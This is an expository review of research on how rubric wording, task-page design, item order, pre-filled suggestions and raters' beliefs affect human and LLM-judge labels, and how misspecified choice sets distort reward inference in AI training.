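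The paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning, so this study can't show what happens when an author redefines "helpful" or adds or omits an item. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned rubrics that differ in these ways to people who judge chatbot replies. Most of the evidence on rubrics comes from language models.

### Rubrics that people write and models apply

Many developers now have language models apply rubrics that people wrote. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call it *rubric execution drift* when a model interprets the same rubric differently as the phrasing, the order of the criteria or the output format changes. Such changes are easy to study because a model can judge the same text thousands of times, but models can be far more sensitive to them than people are. In the Upwork study, five models had an agreement of 0.89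 when the wording stayed the same and between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task, when it changed. Experiments with models can suggest which kinds of wording to test on people, but not how large the effects will be.

Changing an instruction's grammar can affect results more than changing its vocabulary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of a labeling instruction that were supposed to mean the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points. A version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points.

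Examples usually help model judges. When Sharma and colleagues added a few short examples to each criterion, a model's agreement with human experts rose by 1 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that representative examples and context increased agreement with people, while more complex criteria reduced it.

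When Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite and expand each criterion, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. The expanded versions contained examples too, so examples alone don't guarantee an improvement. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis, which is plausible but untested. If the experts judged the reports by the original criteria, the model was in effect applying different ones.

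Automatic rewriting isn't always this harmful. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite rubrics for three datasets, with instructions not to introduce new constructs. Fully rewriting the rubrics caused no detectable change in agreement with people on any of the datasets. The editing model, instructions and rubrics all differed from those in the earlier experiment, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the comparison suggests that rewriting is most harmful when it adds content.

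*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test, reversing the meaning of criteria from 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the chatbots' replies unchanged. A model judge changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of one chatbot's replies and 32.2% of another's. In most other cases, it failed the reply under both the criterion and its reverse.

Some of these double failures may have been correct, because a reply that never mentions a hospital fails both "tells the patient to go to the hospital" and "tells the patient to avoid the hospital". The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also a small, older model. When the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the reply instead, the judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. The study is a good reason to run this test on a model judge before trusting it, but it is weak evidence about how today's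 best models apply rubrics.

Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could often predict the judge's verdict from the criterion without seeing the reply. They take this as a warning that rubric wording may influence verdicts. The classifier may also succeed because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few replies will name the correct starting dose of a drug, for instance, however that requirement is worded.

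In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), Agrawal and Mamidi tested three models that return only choices, scores and probabilities. They collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, chatbot replies and summaries, changing how they presented each request but not the texts. Giving a rating scale three or seven described levels, instead of the original four or five, moved average scores by up to 7.9 points out of 100. The models still ranked the texts in much the same order, so such a change would matter most to a developer who keeps only replies above a fixed score.

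Asking for the worse text instead of the better one had a more serious effect on Clef Flash, which chose the same reply as both more helpful and less helpful in 68% of pairs. For the other two models, the reversed question barely changed how often their choices about helpfulness matched people's. Running the same test on human raters would be useful, because Anthropic's red-team raters had to pick the more harmful reply, and the forbid/allow experiments suggest that people don't always treat opposite questions as opposites.

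### Do definitions correct raters or steer them?

Raters may start with a vague or mistaken idea of a criterion, and a written definition may simply help them apply the same standard more accurately. Alternatively, the definition may lead them toward whatever answer its author had in mind.

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, argues mainly for correction. Gara used language models to place political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, including one for weak to strong commitment to liberal democracy. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties given only the meanings of the two ends of each scale, then scored them again with written definitions. The scores moved by 1.79 points on average, and about one in five moved by at least 3 points.

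The two models also agreed more closely. On the 187 placements both scored in both rounds, the average gap between their scores shrank from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a replication with eight models, the average gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12. Gara reasons that the definitions must have clarified the scales, because an arbitrary shift in scores would not necessarily have made independent raters agree more.

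A definition that pushes every rater toward the same point will make them agree more, even if that point is badly chosen. If a rubric defined "helpful" as "containing the most words", raters could agree perfectly by counting. Gara accepts that the experiment can't show whether raters agreed on the right answer or on an anchor that the rubric supplied.

Gara's main example can support either view. One model scored Israel's Likud party +4 for commitment to liberal democracy when given no definition of the term, and −3 when given one. The definition specified that the scale covered how a party uses power as well as whether it holds elections. It corrected a misreading if the author meant "liberal democracy" to include both, but it changed the question if the author meant only elections. Readers can't tell from the scores which the author meant.

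Definitions also can't remove every ambiguity. The models disagreed most about whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the former rebel group that now governs Syria, was for or against "the regime". Five models scored it −9 or −10, and four scored it between +7 and +8. They agreed on the facts but not on whether "the regime" meant the government the group had overthrown or the one it now ran. A rubric for chatbots can be ambiguous in the same way. If a parent asks how to read a teenager's private messages, the definition of "helpful" has to specify whether the teenager's interests count.

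All the raters in this experiment were language models. Gara wrote the scales and definitions and supplied the human scores used for comparison. The experiment provides a useful method for measuring how much a definition changes answers, but little reason to believe that definitions generally correct answers more than they steer them.

### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

Researchers call a measurement *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures the intended construct. Counting words would be a reliable measure of helpfulness but not a valid one. In the van experiment, raters who had learned to judge by partial return followed that formula much more consistently than untrained raters, but an algorithm trained on their answers drove worse.

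Han and Kim tested whether more agreement among judges means more agreement with people. They broke the rubrics into clauses and had five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, apply each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

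On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the models' agreement with one another by 0.069, from 0.577, while rewriting the other clauses hardly changed it. But the models' agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, well within the range of chance. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

Han and Kim also found slightly lower agreement with people after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others. This happened on all three datasets, though each difference could have been due to chance. Judges may disagree most about the parts of a rubric that require judgment, and rewriting those parts may limit them to one reading, which isn't necessarily the one people had in mind.

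Human scores can help to choose how a rubric should be read. Hong and colleagues turned each rubric into a fixed checklist, had models support their judgments with evidence from the text, and then used 200 human-scored examples to adjust the models' scores to the human scale. With every model they tried, their method matched human essay scores better than four other methods did. On summaries, other methods beat it with two of the four models.

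But matching human scores shows validity only if the raters judged the right construct. Agrawal and Mamidi compared one model's scores for the relevance of summaries with experts' and crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries. The correlation was 0.60 with the experts and 0.06 with the crowd workers. Both groups had rated "relevance", so a developer checking the model against human judgment would first have to decide whose idea of relevance to use.

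## Stated purpose, system names, screen layout and suggested answers

Raters who answer the same question under the same rubric can still produce different labels, because they also respond to what surrounds the question. The task page may include the purpose of their answers, the name of the system they are judging and a claim about how good it is. It may collect several judgments at once or one at a time, and it may already contain an answer for them to check.

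### Beliefs about what the system can do

Under the regret formula, raters compare a drive with perfect driving. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead judge a drive by what they think that driver can manage. Suppose a self-driving car takes a short road along a cliff in one video and a longer road inland in another. The cliff road is the better choice for a car that never makes mistakes but the worse choice for a clumsy one, even if the car in the video got through safely, because a clumsy car that learns to take the cliff road may drive off the edge next time.

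Their *belief-based preference model* has the same form as the regret model but replaces the perfect driver with the one the rater imagines. For a single choice between two roads from the same starting point, it comes down to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(value of A − value of B),

where a road's value is the total the rater expects the imagined driver to earn by taking it. Say the cliff road saves 2 points and a crash costs 50. A rater who imagines a perfect driver sees a gap of 2 in favor of the cliff road and chooses it with probability 0.88. A rater who imagines a 10% chance of a crash subtracts 5 points, sees a gap of 3 the other way, and chooses it only about 5% of the time.

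The researchers tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices by asking 259 participants to compare videos from a driving simulator. They told everyone that the answers would help improve a self-driving car. One group watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then judged 15 pairs of legal drives. In each pair, the car followed the same path for the same time, but one drive was faster and left less room for error.

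People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). A delta of 0.31 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

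This result comes from a heavily filtered sample. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the researchers dropped another 8 at random to make the groups equal. They also kept only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. Participants took the checks and reported their confidence after the introductory videos, so the videos could have affected which people and answers stayed in the analysis.

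The crash video may also have made it easier for people to picture the next car hitting an obstacle, whatever they believed about its abilities. Dandekar and colleagues asked both groups that had watched a video what skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's comments as less favorable about safety. This result fits either explanation. A better test would be to show everyone the same crash and tell half of them that it involved a different car.

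A rater's mistaken beliefs about an agent can make the trained agent worse. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated grid with a cliff, using answers from an artificial rater, and varied how often the agent moved at random. When half of its moves were random, the agent averaged −7.36 points with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed none were. When none were random, it averaged 7.92 with an accurate rater and 3.47 with one who assumed half were. But when 10% were random, it did better with a rater who assumed none were (3.11) than with one who knew the actual rate (1.47).

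The same issue arises when a user asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord about broken heating. Asking when the heating failed is useful only if the chatbot will then write a good letter, so a rater's judgment of the question depends partly on how well they expect the chatbot to write. The task's introduction may have shaped that expectation.

### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Telling people that their answers will train an AI can change those answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that their decisions would train an AI to make offers.

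In five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often than other participants did, even though this cost them money, so that the AI would learn to make fair offers. TRIADS, a data science institute at Washington University that funded the work, reports much the same result when participants expected only other people to meet the AI, and when they expected nobody in the study to meet it, which suggests they weren't just seeking better offers for themselves. Those who had trained the AI kept playing this way when they returned for another session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything.

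The same researchers then changed the AI's role so that it would learn how to respond to offers. People who wanted to earn as much as possible, now and later, would teach it to accept unfair offers, but participants still rejected them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. The result fits equally well with people thinking it over and deciding that fairness was worth the money.

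The announcement changed which move players thought they should choose. It can't have reminded them of a forgotten option, because the game always offers the same two moves. Raters might make a similar adjustment, choosing the reply they think an AI ought to give over the one they would like to receive. Since most paid raters know what their work is for, their labels would contain this adjustment from the start. A developer who wanted to predict ordinary users' choices would have no unaffected labels for comparison.

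### The name on the system

Liberman and colleagues changed how people played a game by calling it the "Wall Street Game". A chatbot's name can also affect how people rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each worked with one of six models. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a weak, a middle and a strong model in the set. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a stronger model for another third, and a weaker one for the rest.

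The page affected people's expectations before they had typed a word:

| What people rated | Scale | Described as stronger | Described accurately | Described as weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use | 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence | 1–7 | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gap between the two misinformed groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 for intelligence. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and people who had expected too little raised them, but a gap remained.

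The remaining gap is striking because the people who gave the higher ratings had used worse models. Nobody can describe the strongest model as stronger than it is, so 36 of the 54 people in the "stronger" group used a model from the weakest tier and none used one from the strongest. For the "weaker" group, the numbers were reversed.

The same imbalance makes the study's findings on behavior harder to interpret. The groups differed most on the acronym task. People who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were about twice as similar to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 is identical). Morabito and colleagues suggest that expectations matter most when a task is open-ended, but acknowledge that everyone did the acronym task last, so the effect may instead have grown over time. People in the "stronger" group may also have sent more messages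 because most of them had a weak model and had to keep asking.

GPT-5's scores for the finished work rose with the model's real tier, but the advertised tier had no detectable effect on them. The scores also did not predict how much people's ratings of the model changed after use. People's reports of whether the model had met their expectations predicted this change much better, which is unsurprising because the same person gave both opinions about the same model.

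The experiment by Morabito and colleagues applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a branded product than to public leaderboards. Participants gave an overall opinion of a system whose name they knew, whereas Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard the researchers cite, hides the names until people have voted. Their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures expectations at least as much as it measures the models is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. Hiding the name is an easy precaution for a labeling page, though it won't work on raters who recognize a model by its style.

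### Five screens for the same tweets

Screen layout can change which labels people choose even when the definitions and examples stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 Americans labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could receive both labels or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial and labeled up to 50 tweets on one of five randomly assigned screen designs. Three people labeled each tweet under each design.

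| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, with "neither" as a third option | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

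A developer who asked about hate speech in a separate first pass would find a quarter more hate speech than one who put both labels on a single screen. Some smaller differences are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the difference between 29.6% and 28.2% is clearly significant, but it is borderline by a rough calculation from the percentages and the number of labels.

The researchers call this problem *annotation sensitivity*, a term that covers its effects on trained models as well as on labels. They trained BERT ten times on the labels from each screen and tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five screens. Their measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model predicts correctly. For offensive language, models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, while the others scored 79.2%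 to 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen models in the middle.

These differences are modest, and a BERT model trained on one screen's labels predicted new labels from that screen no better than models trained on other screens' labels. It would probably have done better if each screen had led people to judge a different concept. This suggests that the screens mainly changed how readily people said yes or how carefully they answered, although BERT may have been too weak to learn subtler differences.

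The screen layout used to collect the test labels also affected the models' scores. When models were tested against single-screen labels, their scores were below average for offensive language and the highest of any test set for hate speech. A developer who collects test labels with only one screen layout could therefore mistake an effect of the layout for a strength or weakness of the model.

### Why the single screen produced fewer labels

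Kern and colleagues offer several explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. People may have ticked one label and moved on, although the instructions allowed them to tick both. If so, they may have favored hate speech because its button came first in the list. Or seeing the two labels together may have made people focus on the difference between them and pick the one that fit best.

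The single screen reduced offensive-language labels by 7 points and hate-speech labels by only 2, compared with the average of the two designs that split each tweet over two screens. This difference would be expected if people stopped after ticking the first button that applied, or if they thought that calling a tweet hate speech made the offensive-language label redundant. The researchers regret not including a sixth design with the buttons in the opposite order, which would have shown how much the order mattered.

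The tutorial's wording may also be partly responsible. It defined offensive language as language that offends people but "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". By that definition, no tweet can be both hate speech and offensive language, yet the tutorial then showed a tweet that supposedly was both. A person who remembered the definition would tick only one box when both labels were on one screen, but might find it absurd to answer no when a separate screen asked only whether a tweet full of slurs was offensive.

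A single screen can also produce more labels than two screens. Kern and colleagues cite an experiment that Jacob Beck and others published in 2022, in which people labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive on a single screen. On two screens, the figure was 35.4% when hate speech came first and 33.8% when it came second. For hate speech labels, the single-screen figure of 41.3% fell between the two-screen figures, which were 46.6% when hate speech came first and 39.3% when it came second. Both experiments show that layout matters, but a developer can't use them to predict whether a new layout will produce more labels or fewer.

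### The order of the items

Labels can also change as a person works through a task. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarizes *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, a 2024 study by largely the same group. The more items people had already labeled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

One possible reason is tiredness. Another is that raters get used to abuse, so a rude tweet seems milder after forty vicious ones than it would have at the start. In that case, they are still paying attention, but their standard for what counts as abusive has changed.

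The five-screen experiment shows a similar pattern. In the two designs where people went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used each label less often when it came second. They labeled 33.5% of tweets as hate speech in the first pass and 31.8% in the second, and the figures for offensive language were 59.0% and 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue, but by the second pass people had also already seen every tweet and judged it by another standard.

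A small order effect does the most damage when everyone sees the items in the same order, because the same items always come late and receive too few labels. Shuffling the order for each person spreads the effect across the dataset. There will still be too few labels on average, but a model is less likely to learn that particular tweets are harmless just because they came at the end of the list.

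### Checking a suggested answer

Developers increasingly have a model suggest labels for people to check, a practice known as *pre-annotation*. This saves time but makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers, not an AI, wrote all the suggestions so that they could control which ones were wrong.

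The researchers varied three things independently. Half of the workers had to type the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "Incorrect". The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers learned that the most accurate tenth would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

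Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference, but the typing requirement did. People who had to type a number rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers. These effects roughly offset each other, with accuracy at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the workers.

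Beck and colleagues see this as people avoiding extra work, a familiar problem in surveys, where respondents learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. That probably explains the errors people let through. Mistaken rejections may instead have dropped because a person has to find the right number in the table before typing it, and may discover along the way that the suggestion was right.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about those attitudes a week earlier, and those who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But this advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected them all would have scored 57%, and one who accepted them all 43%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, distrusting it could easily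 make a worker less accurate.

Workers checking suggested answers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only by applying the rules on the page. On one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with emissions accounting, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Human review is therefore weakest where the label depends on understanding a definition, as most judgments of chatbot replies do.

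The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether seeing a number stopped people from looking for others. It also used questions with right answers. When several answers are defensible, a suggestion may do harm by making people agree. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, raise this concern about ambiguous videos, where people must decide when an event begins and whether it is "normal". They propose measuring the time suggestions save separately from how suggestions change the labels, because a developer who looks only at speed and agreement could count lost disagreement as an improvement.

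### Telling overlooked options from saved effort

Most of the effects in this section could occur even if nobody forgot an option. On the emissions page, for example, both buttons were always in view. The single-screen result is the most plausible exception, because showing each label on a separate screen may remind people to consider it, as a survey checklist does. On a single screen, someone who has just ticked "hate speech" may not consider whether the tweet is also offensive.

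That person's answers look the same as those of someone who thought of the second label and didn't bother to click, or who had grown too tired to read closely. Small changes to the single screen could help to separate these explanations, because each predicts a different result:

| Change | If people overlook the second label | If people avoid extra clicks | If people get tired |
|---|---|---|---|
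| Add a reminder that a tweet can be both | More double labels | Little change | Little change |
| Require a yes or no for each label | More double labels | More double labels | Little change |
| Show the same tweet earlier in the task | Little change | Little change | More labels |

The reminder is the most informative change because it adds no work. If it raised the number of double labels as much as the yes-or-no version did, people probably weren't leaving out the second label to save clicks. That wouldn't prove they had forgotten it, since they might have thought the rules allowed only one. Asking a few of them afterwards whether a tweet can have both labels would help distinguish these explanations.

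The test for tiredness works only if the developer shuffles the items and records where each one appeared. The software in the emissions study shuffled the tables but didn't save their order, so Beck and colleagues couldn't check whether their workers became less careful over time.

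## What a learning algorithm infers when people considered fewer options

A choice reveals what someone values only if we know what else they could have chosen. Someone who orders soup from a full menu probably likes soup, but someone who orders it when the kitchen has run out of everything else may not. Demonstration data likewise contain only the reply a person wrote, so the developer has to assume which other replies they considered and rejected. These assumed options form the *choice set*. If the instructions kept one of them from coming to mind, the person's consideration set was smaller than the choice set, and the algorithm will treat that option as rejected even though the person never considered it.

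### The choice rule

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all human feedback as a choice from a set, including demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off. In their framework, the probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′; θ)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in the choice set C. Here θ stands for what the person values, and r(c; θ) is how good option c is by those values. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, the rule gives the same probabilities as the σ formula for reward models.

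The algorithm works backward from the choice to the person's values with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ).

P(θ) is the belief in θ before the choice, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Every option in C adds to the sum in the choice rule, so an option the person never thought of can still change what the algorithm learns.

### A clarifying question nobody thought of

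Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request, and a demonstrator thinks of only two ways to reply, a short answer and a long one. They write the short one. The algorithm assumes that they also considered asking a clarifying question. It starts with equal belief in two hypotheses about how good each reply is, with β = 1:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: asking is best | 1 | 0 | 2 |
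| Hypothesis 2: asking is no better than a long answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the algorithm used the true set of two answers, both hypotheses would give the short answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Its belief would stay at 50/50, which is correct, because the choice says nothing about asking. With the clarifying question in the set, the probabilities differ:

- **Hypothesis 1:** e/(e + 1 + e²) ≈ 0.245
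- **Hypothesis 2:** e/(e + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.576

Belief in hypothesis 2 rises to 0.576/(0.576 + 0.245), or 70%. After five such demonstrations it reaches 98.6%.

This mistake compounds as data accumulate, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Each reply that isn't a question multiplies the odds in favor of hypothesis 2 by 2.35, whether the demonstrator writes a long answer or a short one, because the hypotheses differ only about asking questions.

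The algorithm can settle on the wrong hypothesis even if the demonstrator overlooks the question only some of the time. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and that, when the demonstrator thinks of asking, they ask 67% of the time. Under these assumptions, the algorithm settles on hypothesis 1 only if they think of asking on more than about 64% of prompts. Below that, more data makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

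### Which mistakes do the most harm

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) named this problem and illustrated it with a trip to a grocery store. A shopper notices an expensive packet of peanuts because of its flashy packaging and buys it. The store also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never sees it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

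The researchers classified such mistakes by whether the person had considered the best option and by how the assumed set of options differed from the real one. They tested each class in simulations of a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from a random set of routes, and the robot inferred from that choice how much the person minded lava and delay. The table shows how much reward the robot lost, on average, by using the wrong set instead of the real one.

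| Did the person consider the best route? | How the robot's assumed set was wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out routes the person considered | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added routes the person did not consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added routes the person did not consider | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The clarifying question belongs in the fourth row if asking really is best, and in the second row if it isn't.

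The averages are rough because each class had only 24 trials. In every class the median loss was zero, so the wrong set often made no difference to the robot's route. The largest loss in the bottom row was 24.7, which accounts for about half of the row's average.

Still, the bottom row can be so bad because the assumed set may include good options the person missed and leave out bad options they rejected, in which case their choice may be the worst one in it. In one case, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route only with shorter routes through less lava and inferred that the person wanted a long trip with plenty of lava. The same happens in the earlier example if the algorithm assumes the demonstrator chose between a short answer and a question. Under hypothesis 1, the short answer is then the worse option,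 and one demonstration raises belief in hypothesis 2 to 73% instead of 70%.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns every harmful case into an equally helpful one, provided the person would make the same choice from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is then zero if each set is equally likely to be the real one. This result doesn't apply when instructions make people forget options, because the real set is then consistently the smaller one.

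Another simulation resembles a wording effect. The researchers reasoned that people may take the word "goal" to mean "end", so their simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal square. The robot treated the goal as one of several features of the grid, and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't finish at the goal. The person's actual route was long and crossed some lava, and the robot's resulting beliefs led to a loss of 0.666, nearly three times the average for the fourth row. No real people took part, so the simulation shows how much damage this reading of "goal" could do but not how common it is.

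### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming a large set of options, because it is more likely to include everything the person considered. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring toward a small one. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have carried the coffee perfectly will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

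Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, in the worst case, a robot that assumes a person had more options than they did becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes too few learns nothing. The proofs apply to people who always choose the best option they have. The result for too few options also requires that the person really had every option the robot assumed.

The two recommendations protect against different parts of the worst case, because a large set restores bad options that the person rejected, while a small set removes good ones that they missed. The small set is safer when the wording kept the person from considering the best option. In the clarifying-question example, it keeps the belief at 50/50, while a large set produces the error. But if a demonstrator did consider asking and decided against it, a small set makes the algorithm ignore that useful judgment.

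The papers' results on confidence also differ. In the grid simulations, when the person had considered the best route, extra options usually lowered the robot's confidence in its conclusions. Jonnavittula and Losey, however, proved that extra options can never lower a robot's confidence. The results probably differ because the simulated robot's model of people allowed for some random errors, which the proof rules out.

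A developer who wants a small set of options still has to decide which to include. Waiting for people to reveal their options takes too long, because people trying to teach well avoid showing bad ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that a fairly reliable teacher (β = 5) who could either tilt the cup or flip it over would have at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead creates alternatives by adding small errors to the person's own movements, or by using fewer or steadier joystick commands. Ten students tested it on three tasks, and it estimated their goals more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything.

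It is unclear how accurate the algorithm's assumptions about which options people considered have to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model of human behavior can, in contrived cases, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better guesses about what people considered should usually make the inferred reward more accurate.

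### Demonstrations that become comparisons

When developers train a chatbot to imitate demonstrations, they don't specify which replies the demonstrators chose from. But the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so making the demonstrated reply more likely makes others less likely. A chatbot whose demonstrators never ask questions will therefore learn to ask few.

Some newer methods make the assumption explicit. The method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts a chatbot to one person's writing using fewer than ten examples, and treats each example as better than anything the chatbot writes for the same prompt. This worked well for copying the style of emails and articles. But if the chatbot responds to an ambiguous prompt with a good clarifying question, the method ranks the question below the demonstrator's example,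 even if the demonstrator never thought of asking one.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a reward model similarly, treating demonstrations as winners and the chatbot's replies as losers. On a public test of reward models, this raised average accuracy from 56% to 70%, but accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it may have happened because the demonstrations contained few refusals, which would have led the method to mark most refusals as losers.

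### When both replies are on the screen

Forgotten options are less of a problem in pairwise comparisons, because the rater can see both replies and the algorithm knows what they were. However, the rater may notice only some of the replies' qualities. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, put this into a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)), summed over the qualities the rater notices.

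Here aₖ and bₖ are the two replies' scores on quality k, and wₖ is how much the rater cares about it.

For the user who wants a letter to their landlord, a rater might compare a finished letter containing invented dates with a question about when the heating failed. In this example, the letter is 1 point better on completeness and 1 point worse on accuracy, and the rater gives completeness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. If she notices both qualities, the letter scores 1 point lower overall, and she chooses the letter 27% of the time. If the word "complete" draws her attention away from accuracy, the letter scores 1 point higher, and she chooses it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on her choices will then learn that the letter is better, although her values haven't changed.

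Bower and Balzano assume that people notice the qualities on which two items differ most, so their model covers the effect of the items but not of the question's wording. They cite an experiment in which people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. People chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time. If their choices depended on a single score for each district, they would have chosen A over C almost every time, but they did so only 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that people relied on the most obvious difference when there was one and considered more features when two districts looked alike.

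Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows why close votes are hard to interpret. In Xing's model, the gap that a reward model learns between two replies is the true gap multiplied by the rater's attention, plus any habitual bias. Without that bias, a reply that is 4 points better wins 60% of the time when attention is 0.1, and so does a reply that is only 0.4 points better when attention is 1. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a difference is small, or large but mostly missed by raters.

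Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about each pair. Suppose reply A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would score A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. It would rank B first because B beat C so often. If raters were equally inattentive to every pair, the scores would be closer together but their order would still be correct.

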